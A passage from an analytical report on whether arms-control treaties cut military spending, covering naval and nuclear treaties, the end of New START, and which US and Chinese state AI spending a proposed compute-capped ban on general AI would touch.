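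Critics of arms control, among them the strategist Colin Gray in *House of Cards* (1992) and Dodge in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026), argue that agreements follow better relations instead of causing them. Koubi's finding that buildups slow before agreements suggests that this happens.

But a treaty can also slow spending before it is signed, as may have happened with Japan's naval cut of November 1921. In such cases, a study that counts all earlier cuts as part of the no-treaty baseline will understate the treaty's savings.

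States may also sign because they would otherwise spend more. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models two rivals bargaining over whether one of them will arm. If that state would not arm even without an agreement, the two have nothing to negotiate. Agreements therefore occur only where a state would have spent money on weapons, and its rival might have spent more in response. Comparing such states with ones that never needed a treaty makes the savings look too small. The Washington powers are an example, since they met during a battleship race.

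Koubi's evidence doesn't settle which bias is larger. A slowing buildup might have stopped without a treaty, or it might have picked up again.

States also choose which weapons to limit. Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals need enough access to check compliance, but that this access can expose military secrets, so they mostly limit weapons they can count without inspectors. Between the wars these were large warships, which took years to build, usually in the open. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory making civilian planes could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked air and land forces, but Britain feared they would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the powers spent less on large warships but continued to arm in other ways. Because past treaties usually left close substitutes unrestricted, they probably show more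 reallocation than a treaty covering all of them would.

### Lessons from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Researchers have worked hardest on the selection problem for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. A country that never wanted the bomb looks the same in the data as one that the treaty held back, since both joined and neither built one. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 statistical studies. Six associated the treaty with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

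In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to solve this by estimating how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then comparing members with very similar non-members. Non-members had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for members. As CSIS points out, governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so no model can match countries perfectly on them. But these hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

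Applying this method to military budgets would be harder. About 190 countries have joined the NPT, at many different times, while the Washington treaty had five signers and SALT had two. The signers were also the strongest military powers of their day, so in 1972 no country outside SALT resembled the United States or the Soviet Union.

Spy satellites might help separate a treaty's effect on military spending from the spending plans that led to it. According to Coe and Vaynman, talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in SALT because satellites had by then made it possible to count launchers. If so, the timing of the agreement didn't depend only on the superpowers' spending plans, and a statistician could use the satellites' influence on timing to isolate the treaty's effect. This works only if satellites did not affect budgets in other ways, and they probably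 did, by correcting exaggerated fears of the rival's forces.

### Too few agreements

Even without any selection, a small saving would be hard to detect. Suppose military spending typically moves up or down by 20 percent over a few years for reasons unrelated to treaties. With 16 independent agreements, the average change after signing has a standard error of 20/√16 = 5 percentage points, so the effect would have to be about 10 percent for a researcher to be confident that it was not chance. Detecting an effect of 3 percent would take about 180 agreements. The treaties of the early 1990s probably lowered American defense spending directly by less than 3 percent.

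The agreements also differ so much that their average effect depends on which ones a researcher includes. The Washington treaty stopped work on half-built battleships, while the 1972 launcher freeze stopped almost nothing on the American side. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the Cold War, the great-power rivalries between the world wars, and the conflict over Iraq's weapons together account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Weighting agreements by the money involved would make the result depend largely on two of those cases.

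Counting each signer separately adds less information than it seems to. If 16 treaties have five signers each, a researcher has 80 observations, but the signers of a treaty share its circumstances. All five Washington powers had just fought the same world war, and all later went through the Depression. If the correlation among signers of the same treaty is 0.6, the 80 observations are worth about as much as 24 independent ones:

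$$\frac{80}{1 + 4 \times 0.6} \approx 24$$

Treating them as 80 doesn't change the estimate, but it makes the margin of error look almost half as large as it really is.

The periods after different agreements also overlap. START and START II were both signed within three years after the CFE treaty, and CFE was signed within three years after the INF Treaty. If spending falls in those years, a simple before-and-after study counts the same fall as an effect of several treaties.

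The spending figures are another source of error. ICPSR's *New tool enables more robust research on world military spending* describes older datasets as having gaps, discrepancies and incompatible currencies or methods. Barnum and colleagues published the Global Military Spending Dataset in 2025 to fix these problems. Random errors only make an estimate less precise, but if governments start hiding spending when they sign a treaty, the treaty will seem to have saved more than it did.

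### Models of particular arms races

Arms-race models follow a group of rivals year by year. In Richardson's model, a treaty could weaken each side's reaction to the other or reduce the spending that doesn't depend on the rival. Researchers can test whether either changed when the treaty was signed, though most arms-race models have assumed that both stay constant.

Lucier's *Changes in the Values of Arms Race Parameters* (1979) drops that assumption. It uses a model that treats budgets as the product of organizational routine, and it predicts when the model's main parameter should change. British, Japanese and American naval spending between the wars was consistent with these predictions. But a break in 1922 would not prove that the Washington treaty caused it, because countries were demobilizing after the war and Britain was trying to cut public spending at the same time. A break in 1972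 would be just as hard to attribute to arms control, because the United States was withdrawing from Vietnam.

Majeski and Jones (1981), in *Arms Race Modeling*, tested whether a rival's past spending helps to predict a state's spending once the state's own past spending is known. In most of their twelve cases the rivals' spending was independent, and where it was not, Richardson's equations fitted poorly. If rivals do set their budgets independently, a treaty that restrains one state will not lead the other to save more than the treaty requires. But the test could miss some reactions, since a government may respond to its rival's existing weapons rather than its latest budget. Rattinger, in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, also warned that researchers needed to study how the usual methods perform on such short data series.

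A state's position in a race also affects the baseline. Koubi (1998), in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, found that countries spend more on developing a weapon when they are technologically level, and that both tend to spend more as the one behind catches up. If rivals sign during that catch-up, a baseline projected from earlier years will be too low, and so will the estimated savings.

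In *The Arms Acquisition Process*, Bolks and Stoll (2000) counted weapons instead of spending. They modeled the number of capital ships in the major powers' navies from 1860 to 1986, accounting for the threat each country faced and its domestic politics, and judged that the approach worked well. Ship counts avoid the problems of secret budgets and currency conversion. They can show whether a treaty reduced the class of ship it limited, but not where the money went.

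### Later research

Few researchers have followed up on Koubi's question about budgets. Lippert's 2024 study compared 22 European agreements on conventional forces, but it measured whether each agreement succeeded, not how much money it saved. Agreements between rival great powers were more likely to fail if they set national limits or gave no role to an outside body. According to the Peace Research Center Prague, Tobias Risse found that democracies support limits on conventional weapons whoever proposes them, but support nuclear limits only when democracies lead. Findings like these could help statisticians estimate which states are likely to sign an agreement, as Fuhrmann and Lupu did for the NPT.

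Studies of NATO come closer to measuring an agreement's effect on budgets. Aguirre Salazar (2020), in *To Pay or NATO Pay*, estimated what members would have spent without the alliance and found that membership moved spending toward NATO's target of 2 percent of national output, especially when members faced no outside threat. *NATO Membership and Defense Spending*, by Kuokštytė, Ivanov and colleagues, matches countries that joined after 1990 with similar countries that did not, then compares how spending changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences.

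There seems to be no equivalent study of arms limits. Synthetic control, another modern method, combines several non-signers into an artificial country whose past spending closely tracks the signer's. It would not work well for the Washington treaty because the leading naval powers all signed.

### Separating a cut from a reallocation

Total spending shows whether a treaty saved money, but not why. Koubi's finding that spending was no lower in the long run could mean that the treaties prevented little spending on the weapons they limited, or that they prevented a lot and states spent all of that money on other weapons. Deciding between these explanations requires data on spending by weapon class, for signers and for comparable non-signers.

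Suppose every state starts with a budget of 100 and spends 30 of it on the class of weapon a treaty will limit. Relations then improve, and non-signers cut every part of their budgets by a tenth. The table shows two possible outcomes for signers.

| | Limited class | Other weapons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states before | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Non-signers after | 27 | 63 | 90 |
| Signers after, if money moved | 12 | 75 | 87 |
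| Signers after, if it did not | 24 | 63 | 87 |

A before-and-after comparison gives a saving of 13 in both cases. Comparing totals with the non-signers gives the correct saving, 3, but this is also the same in both cases. Only splitting spending by class shows whether money moved. Where it did, the treaty prevented 15 of spending and caused 12 of new spending, an offset ratio of 0.8. Where it did not, the treaty prevented 3 and caused no new spending, so the ratio is 0.

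A comparison of military spending by signers and non-signers should begin before negotiations do, so that it includes the cost of bargaining chips. It should also use non-signers whose spending the treaty doesn't affect. If a non-signer spends less because its rival has accepted limits, the treaty's savings will look too small.

The 1902 agreements between Argentina and Chile might suit this design better than the great-power treaties. Brazil, the region's other large naval power, did not sign them. The border settlement should have lowered both army and naval spending, but the naval limits applied only to ships. If naval spending fell further than army spending in Argentina and Chile but not in Brazil, the limits would be the most likely cause.

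Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* lists agreements proposed since 1945, including those that governments never signed. States whose talks failed could serve as a comparison group for states that signed, since both were willing to negotiate. The comparison would be imperfect because talks sometimes fail when one side wants to keep building, as Britain did with cruisers in 1927.

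The harder data to find are budgets broken down by weapon class, since long, detailed series exist for only a few countries.

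## Did spending rise when limits ended?

When a treaty ends, researchers can compare a country's spending with and without the limit. If the treaty held spending down, spending on the weapons it limited should then rise by more than new threats alone would cause. Four agreements have ended since 2002: the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty, the CFE Treaty on conventional forces, and New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

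If a treaty also shifted money to other weapons, some of it should shift back when the treaty ends. Suppose a treaty prevents 20 units a year of missile spending and the government spends 15 of them on other weapons, an offset ratio of 0.75. When the treaty ends and nothing else changes, missile spending rises by 20, other spending falls by 15 and the total rises by 5. In general, the total rises by (1 − r)P, where P is the spending the treaty prevented on the weapons it limited and r is the offset ratio. A new threat would probably raise most parts of the budget together, so the effect of ending a treaty should be faster growth in spending on the weapons it limited than in the rest of the budget.

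If a treaty allows more weapons than a state wants, the limit doesn't reduce the state's spending, and ending the limit doesn't raise it. Governments also tend to leave a treaty when they want a weapon it forbids, so the treaty may have held back spending for only a short time before it ended.

### Missile defense after 2002

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. The budget of the Pentagon's missile-defense agency rose from about $4.8 billion in fiscal 2001 to $7.8 billion in 2002. For the rest of the decade it stayed between about $7 billion and $9.5 billion.

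The timing does not fit a simple treaty effect, because Bush asked Congress for most of the increase in the summer of 2001, while the treaty was in force and before the September 11 attacks. The threat had also grown, since North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998. Bush left the treaty because it stood in the way of the larger program he wanted. The treaty may have delayed that program a little, since President Bill Clinton put off a decision to deploy a national missile defense in September 2000, citing doubts about the technology and objections from Russia and American allies. If the treaty caused that delay, it saved perhaps $3 billion a year for a year or two.

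Missile defense grew faster than the rest of the defense budget only briefly. Its share of defense spending rose from about 1.4 percent in 2001 to 2.2 percent in 2002, then fell to about 1.2 percent by 2008 as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan raised total spending. By 2017 the United States had 44 long-range interceptors at two sites, in Alaska and California, fewer than the 100 that the ABM Treaty had allowed at one site.

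A much larger increase came 24 years after the withdrawal. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book* (2026), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, lists a 2027 request of $85.8 billion for missile defense, up from $43.3 billion for 2026. Liang (2026), in *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*, gives $68.3 billion for 2026. The $25 billion difference is about the size of a one-time sum that Congress gave in 2025 to Golden Dome, President Trump's plan for a nationwide defense, so Liang's comparison is probably fairer.

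Much of the 2027 money would replace interceptors that American forces fired in the war against Iran. These mainly stop short- and medium-range missiles, which the ABM Treaty did not cover. Golden Dome would get $17.9 billion, partly for interceptors in space, which the treaty banned. The system in Alaska and California would get about $3 billion. Roughly a quarter of the request is therefore for the kind of defense the treaty restricted. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* includes $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, so Congress may not provide the full amount.

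### The INF and CFE treaties

The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a cruise missile that the treaty banned. Russia had developed that missile while the treaty was in force, so most of its cost came before the treaty ended. The Pentagon's 2020 budget request included only about $100 million for research on missiles in the formerly banned ranges, out of a defense budget of about $750 billion. The Army saved time and money by adapting existing weapons. Its Typhon launcher, which reached the first units within four years of the withdrawal, fires the Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile from a truck.

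The Pentagon wanted these missiles mainly because of China, which had never signed the INF Treaty and had built hundreds of missiles of these ranges. But the treaty had kept the United States from matching them on land, so its end caused some new spending. Total military spending may have risen by less than that amount, because missiles on land can partly replace missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty never limited.

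The CFE treaty is a clearer case. Russia stopped observing it in December 2007 and formally withdrew in November 2023, when NATO also suspended it. Adjusted for inflation, military spending by NATO's European members fell from about 2009 to 2014, while the financial crisis strained their budgets. If the treaty's ceilings had been holding spending down, it should have begun to rise in 2008. Spending began to recover after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and rose steeply after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The European members and Canada together spent about 1.4 percent of their output on defense in 2014 and about 2 percent in 2024.

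Russia's rearmament fits the date of the suspension better, since it announced a ten-year weapons program of about 20 trillion rubles around 2010. But Russia, like the NATO countries, already had fewer tanks west of the Urals than the treaty allowed, so the ceilings were not stopping it from buying more. Russia objected mainly to the treaty's limits on stationing weapons near its northern and southern borders. The program followed a 2008 war with Georgia that had exposed how old Russian equipment was, and oil revenue helped pay for it.

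### What a larger nuclear force would cost

New START expired on February 5, 2026. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, or 800 including launchers not in use. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Potential Costs of Expanding U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2020) estimated what the Pentagon would pay to return to the levels of three earlier treaties. It compared loading more warheads on planned missiles and bombers with buying more missiles and bombers.

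| Target level | How the Pentagon gets there | One-time cost (billions of 2020 dollars) | Added cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow Treaty, 1,700 to 2,200 warheads | Keep current plans | 0 | 0 |
| START II, 3,000 to 3,500 warheads | Load more warheads | 0.1 | 0 |
| START II, 3,000 to 3,500 warheads | Buy more missiles, submarines and bombers | 114–172 | 3–8 |
| START I, 6,000 warheads | Load nearly to the maximum and buy what is still missing | 88–149 | 4–10 |
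| START I, 6,000 warheads | Buy up to 1,600 missiles and bombers | 410–439 | 24–28 |

The lowest level costs nothing because the United States already had more than 1,900 warheads, counting the weapons on its bombers. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

The United States could add warheads to its missiles quickly because the missiles have empty places and the warheads are in storage. A Minuteman III carries one warhead and has room for three. A Trident submarine missile carries about four on average and has room for eight. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* that the United States has about 3,700 warheads in its stockpile, of which about 1,770 are deployed. At the START II level, loading would cost about $90,000 for each added warhead, while buying new missiles and bombers to carry them would cost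 $100 million to $150 million.

Some bombers could also return to nuclear missions cheaply. The United States had converted about 30 B-52s to conventional weapons to comply with New START, and the Air Force estimated in 2024 that restoring some of them would cost $4.5 million (Albon 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). At least some land-based Minuteman missiles would first need new hardware to carry several warheads, and the time and cost are unclear, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable*. Carrying more warheads also shortens a missile's range, which could force submarines to patrol closer to their targets.

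Most new costs would fall decades later because the United States is already replacing all its long-range weapons. Production of the planned submarines, missiles and bombers will run until the late 2030s or early 2040s. The Congressional Budget Office assumed that any extra weapons would be built at the end of those production runs, when each costs least. Faster delivery would require new factories or shipyards.

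The estimates are probably too low because they leave out new bases and the Energy Department's cost of making warheads, which the office roughly put at $15 million to $20 million each. Reaching the START I level might require about 3,000 new warheads, which would add $45 billion to $60 billion. Losing the treaty's inspections could also raise spending, since the United States might want more satellites to watch Russian forces. Two recent missile-warning satellites had cost about $1.1 billion each.

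### Decisions since the treaty expired

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump declined, calling the treaty "badly negotiated" and asking for a "new, improved, and modernized" one. Schneider (2026, *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*) reports this with approval. Washington wanted China included. Talks on a replacement had not begun by late September 2026, according to DeCamp (2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

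By July 2026, the United States had not announced any increase in deployed warheads, even according to Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, who blamed Washington for the treaty's end. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026) quotes him complaining that the United States had confirmed it was ready to load stored warheads and convert aircraft.

A Pentagon review of nuclear strategy may weaken the case for a larger long-range force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes a planned shift toward shorter-range tactical weapons, which New START never limited, and away from the aim of destroying an enemy's nuclear forces. The Navy expects to request $6.1 billion by 2031 to develop a new tactical weapon, a sea-launched cruise missile, but the Pentagon called for that missile in 2018, when New START was in force.

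The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts $98 billion for nuclear weapons in the 2027 request, up 13 percent from $87 billion the year before. The whole defense request grew by about half, to $1.54 trillion, so the nuclear share would fall from roughly 9 percent to 6 percent. Congress may refuse the $350 billion that Trump requested outside the regular budget, but the center's *FY 2027 SASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026) shows the Senate Armed Services Committee authorizing 28 percent more for defense than Congress had the year before. If New START had been holding down nuclear spending, that spending should have grown faster than the rest of the budget when the limits ended.

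Russia publishes too little about its nuclear spending for a similar check. Its 2026 budget, adopted before the treaty expired, set defense spending at about 12.9 trillion rubles, slightly below the 2025 figure, and much of that money goes to the war in Ukraine.

Some American officials want forces that New START would have ruled out. According to Liang, a Pentagon official told Congress in April 2026 that the Navy might buy three more Columbia-class missile submarines, beyond the planned 12. The admiral commanding American forces in the Pacific called for 200 B-21 bombers instead of 100. The existing plan has about 785 missiles, silos and bombers, and the treaty's limit was 800. Three more submarines would add 48 missiles. Either step would have broken the limit unless the United States retired other weapons or made some bombers conventional. At the Congressional Budget Office's prices,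 the extra submarines would cost about $25 billion and the extra bombers about $50 billion, in 2020 dollars.

Neither purchase is settled, and the bombers would also have conventional missions. Other spending that looks like expansion may be replacement. The Air Force may buy land for 120 new missile silos (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*), but they would be part of its revised plan to replace the Minuteman missile with the Sentinel.

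### Modernization, Ukraine and China

American nuclear budgets had been climbing for a decade under New START's limits. Every two years the Congressional Budget Office projects the cost of nuclear forces over the next ten years, and its estimate more than doubled between 2017 and 2025:

| Year of estimate | Period covered | Cost (billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017–2026 | 400 |
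| 2019 | 2019–2028 | 494 |
| 2021 | 2021–2030 | 634 |
| 2023 | 2023–2032 | 756 |
| 2025 | 2025–2034 | 946 |

Part of each increase in the ten-year cost estimates comes from moving the period forward into more expensive years. But most of the latest increase in planned budgets came from higher costs in the years that both estimates cover, mainly for the Sentinel missile, command systems and warhead factories (Congressional Budget Office, 2025). The nuclear share of defense funding rose from 3.9 percent in 2014 to 7.4 percent in 2025, while the treaty's limits did not change.

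The 2027 increase continues this trend. Liang attributes it to modernization programs entering full production, and the Columbia submarine alone would get $6.6 billion more than in 2026. Washington designed these programs to fit within New START. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says that the United States and Russia both planned their modernization on the assumption that neither would exceed the treaty's force levels. The cap on numbers thus did little to stop each weapon from becoming more expensive.

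China's buildup also predates the end of New START. By the Pentagon's estimates, the Chinese stockpile grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. In 2023 a commission appointed by Congress recommended planning to load more American warheads, and Congress later demanded annual briefings on the commission's recommendations, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*. If Washington expands its forces in the 2030s, it may do so because of China, and the end of New START may only have removed an obstacle.

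The war in Ukraine affects the wider defense budget more than the nuclear one, and it helped end New START, since Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while fighting Ukraine and its Western backers. Comparing budgets before and after 2026 would therefore overstate how much the treaty restrained spending, because some of that restraint came from better relations.

### Do treaties restrain rivals at all?

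Dodge argues that a rival's political goals determine what it builds, and that American restraint has little effect. She points out that Russia and China did not follow when the United States nearly stopped modernizing its nuclear forces after the Cold War. She also cites the end of the ABM Treaty. Its supporters had warned that Moscow would answer American defenses with more missiles, but in 2002 the two countries signed the Moscow Treaty, which reduced their long-range forces.

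That example is weaker than it looks because both governments already wanted smaller forces in 2002, and Russia could not have afforded a buildup. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. He may have wanted these weapons anyway and used the withdrawal as an excuse. But if they were a real response, it took years to appear, so the lack of an immediate reaction in 2002 proves little.

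Russia's behavior under New START is also hard to reconcile with Dodge's claim that adversaries ignore treaties when they become inconvenient. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that almost two years after Russia suspended its participation, American officials still had "high confidence" that it had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits. Dodge could answer that the limits suited Russia, which offered to keep them. In that case the limits saved Russia little money, and ending them should not raise its spending much.

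Dodge also says that the United States strictly follows treaties and cancels programs that might violate even their spirit. If she is right, treaties hold down American spending, and their end should raise American budgets more than Russian ones. The requests for more submarines and bombers fit that prediction, though the military has not yet received either.

In 2014 the Arms Control Association, which supports such treaties, argued that reducing the nuclear force would save money. The Congressional Budget Office's 2020 prices support this for cuts to submarines, missiles and bombers. Each Columbia submarine the Navy does not build saves about $8.5 billion, including its missiles, and about $180 million a year in running costs. Cutting only warheads saves almost nothing, as the START estimates showed. Dodge's objection is about whether such cuts require a treaty. If Russia would build the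 same force either way, Washington could save the money by cutting alone, but it would give up any chance of Russian restraint in return.

### How large is the effect, and how soon?

The ABM and INF treaties banned whole types of defense or missile, and new American programs began soon before or after each one ended. New START and the CFE treaty capped forces at levels that governments were mostly content with, and no comparable rise in spending followed. Even in the ABM and INF cases, the sums were small. The $3 billion rise in missile defense funding in 2002 was under 1 percent of the defense budget, and the first request for missiles that the INF Treaty had banned was about 0.01 percent.

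The end of New START could eventually have a larger effect on spending. If the United States spread the cost of the largest expansion over 20 years, it would pay about $21 billion a year to buy the weapons and then $24 billion to $28 billion a year to operate them, in 2020 dollars. Each annual cost is about 3 percent of the 2020 defense budget. Most of that spending could not begin before the late 2030s. The cost of new battleships also appeared mainly after the naval limits lapsed in 1936. A study of the three years after New START would miss the increase, and a study of the 2040s would have to separate it from the effects of 15 years of Chinese and Russian decisions.

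## Which state spending on AI would a ban on general AI touch?

Governments pay for little of the general AI that a ban would restrict. Companies train nearly all of the most capable models with their own money and their investors'. The naval and nuclear treaties, by contrast, limited ships and missiles that governments had bought or planned to buy, so stopping one saved public money, at least until the government spent it elsewhere. How much state spending a ban on general AI would prevent depends on what its text forbids and which budget lines it covers.

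### What the proposed bans would forbid

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but it would halt progress well before that point, to prevent general AI that could automate AI research.

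Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits computation instead. It counts the arithmetic operations that computers perform during training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site; approved methods only |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions |
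| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Banned, with possible exceptions |

People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had already passed the 10²⁴ limit by mid-2025, but nobody could improve them much.

Reaching these limits costs little. An H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 10²⁴ operations take about 560,000 chip-hours, which would have cost $1 million to $2 million at 2025 rental prices of $2 to $3 an hour. A run of 10²² operations would have cost less than $20,000.

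Narrow AI would stay legal, but the larger narrow models would lose their secrecy. A navy that wanted to train a submarine-detection model with more than 10²² operations would have to show the treaty's technical body all its training code and its sonar recordings, and a Chinese inspector could veto the project. Few navies would accept that, but they could keep the model small or ask for an exception. The draft's main examples of exceptions, self-driving cars and medical technology, are civilian, and Washington or Beijing could block any other exception.

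The draft also forbids some research on better training methods. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to declared sites open to inspection. Governments would have to pay for inspectors and for intelligence work to find hidden chips. If the US government seized private chips, it might have to compensate the owners.

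Other proposals would restrict governments less. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would ban only AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would encourage "tool AI" that lacks at least one of them. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) suggests a training cap of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the draft treaty's. At the same prices, a run that size would cost $1 billion to $2 billion, so few government projects would come near the cap.

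*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) focuses on enforcement and describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training above a critical size, either through licenses and export controls on chips or through limits built into the hardware. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), most proposals use a training limit of this kind, though some researchers want to combine it with other measures. A ban on general AI would have to separate it from narrow AI, and the amount of computation only roughly distinguishes the two.

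Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on computation alone would not stop progress, because algorithms and training data would keep improving. Finke expects governments to raise the cap in stages, and recommends letting a country withdraw on four months' notice, about the time it took to build the fastest-constructed frontier data center. A government that expected the limits to end that quickly would have reason to keep its data centers and researchers.

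In 2026, AI company leaders and employees called for slower development, a much milder measure than a ban. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposed a general pause but proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Under such rules companies would still build general models and governments could still buy them, slightly later. Pacing would therefore prevent almost no state spending and would add the cost of evaluators.

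### Sorting the American budget

State AI spending has four parts: building general models, buying access to commercial ones, narrow military and intelligence systems, and shared inputs such as chips, data centers and staff. American budgets do not use these categories. The Pentagon's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $112.5 billion for AI, command systems and autonomous systems, about 8 percent of the $1.45 trillion request.

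| Budget line | Billions of dollars | Part of state AI spending | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and other autonomous or remotely operated systems | 54.0 | Narrow systems | Legal |
| Maven and the Joint Fires Network, which help commanders find and share targets | 2.3 | Mostly narrow systems | Legal, but without newer general models |
| Government-owned AI infrastructure | 46.0 | Mostly shared inputs, some model building | Legal at declared sites; large training runs banned |
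| Applying in-house and commercial AI | 6.8 | Commercial access and narrow systems, mixed | Legal with existing models |
| AI research | 2.2 | Cannot be sorted | Some of it banned |
| Remainder | 1.2 | Cannot be sorted | Unknown |

Half of the money is for narrow systems, which none of these proposals would forbid, and much of that half is hardly AI spending. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) breaks down $39.2 billion of the drone money. About $16.9 billion would buy the machines, $13.5 billion would pay for logistics such as leased sites and container platforms, and $4.3 billion would train and support their operators. Only $4.5 billion is for the software and testing that let the machines work together.

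These budget lines are too new to support a projection of spending without a treaty. The Pentagon first gave autonomy its own budget category in its 2026 request, at $13.4 billion, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports $4.2 billion for the infrastructure program in the 2027 procurement request and nothing in the two years before.

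The $46 billion infrastructure line is the hardest to judge. It would pay for government-owned data centers, regional computing centers near military commands, and containers of chips that units could take into the field. It would also fund a "strategic training core," which might train general models, but the Pentagon does not give its cost. Under the draft treaty, the data centers could keep running existing models. The containers would be a problem, because larger chip clusters would have to stay at declared sites and the treaty body would have to approve each move, normally after 14 days' notice. A ban might prevent a small part of this spending or most of it, depending on how much is for training and mobile computing.

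The $6.8 billion line mixes commercial and in-house AI, and even a system with one purpose may contain a general model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes defense contractors partnering with AI companies to build military tools on frontier models. A targeting system built this way would count as narrow by its task but general by its software. The Pentagon also wants $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence." The details are classified, and it is unclear whether the table's totals include this money. American intelligence agencies also keep their AI budgets secret.

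Civil research is small by comparison. Federal agencies outside the Pentagon have spent roughly $3 billion a year on AI research in the mid-2020s. The published totals do not separate research on general methods from research on uses such as medicine and weather forecasting.

The Pentagon may never receive about three-quarters of the money it requested for AI and autonomy, because the infrastructure line and $39.2 billion of the drone money depend on a separate $350 billion bill that Republicans would have to pass without Democratic votes. A September report from the Congressional Research Service (2026) confirms that the Pentagon requested drone and AI funds this way. President Trump asked for the bill again in November (Rainey, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, 2026). But Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a bill of that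 size was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026).

The Senate Appropriations Committee has moved some of the requested money into the regular budget, including $3 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group and $2 billion for defenses against drones. Without the separate bill or such additions, the request for AI and autonomy falls from $112.5 billion to between $24 billion and $27 billion.

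Drones already compete with other weapons for funds. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that if the reconciliation bill failed, the Pentagon would ask how many "exquisite" weapons it was willing to sacrifice for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Some of the money for narrow AI would therefore come from ships, aircraft and missiles with or without a ban.

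### China

Estimates of Chinese state spending on AI differ by a factor of ten or more because they count different things. China's published defense budget has no line for AI. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that the government spent between $2 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research in 2018, including military research. In 2021 the center used procurement records to estimate that the Chinese military was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI systems. Both estimates predate the boom in general AI models.

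Bank of America's analysts forecast in 2025 that investment in Chinese AI would reach $84 billion to $98 billion that year, counting data centers and equipment but not research. They expected the government to provide up to about $56 billion and the large internet companies about $24 billion. State and business spending are hard to separate, though, because state-owned companies build many of the data centers. If the forecast is roughly right, the Chinese state pays for far more of the shared inputs than the US government does, and a ban that left data centers idle could prevent more state spending in China than in the United States.

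### Companies pay for most general AI

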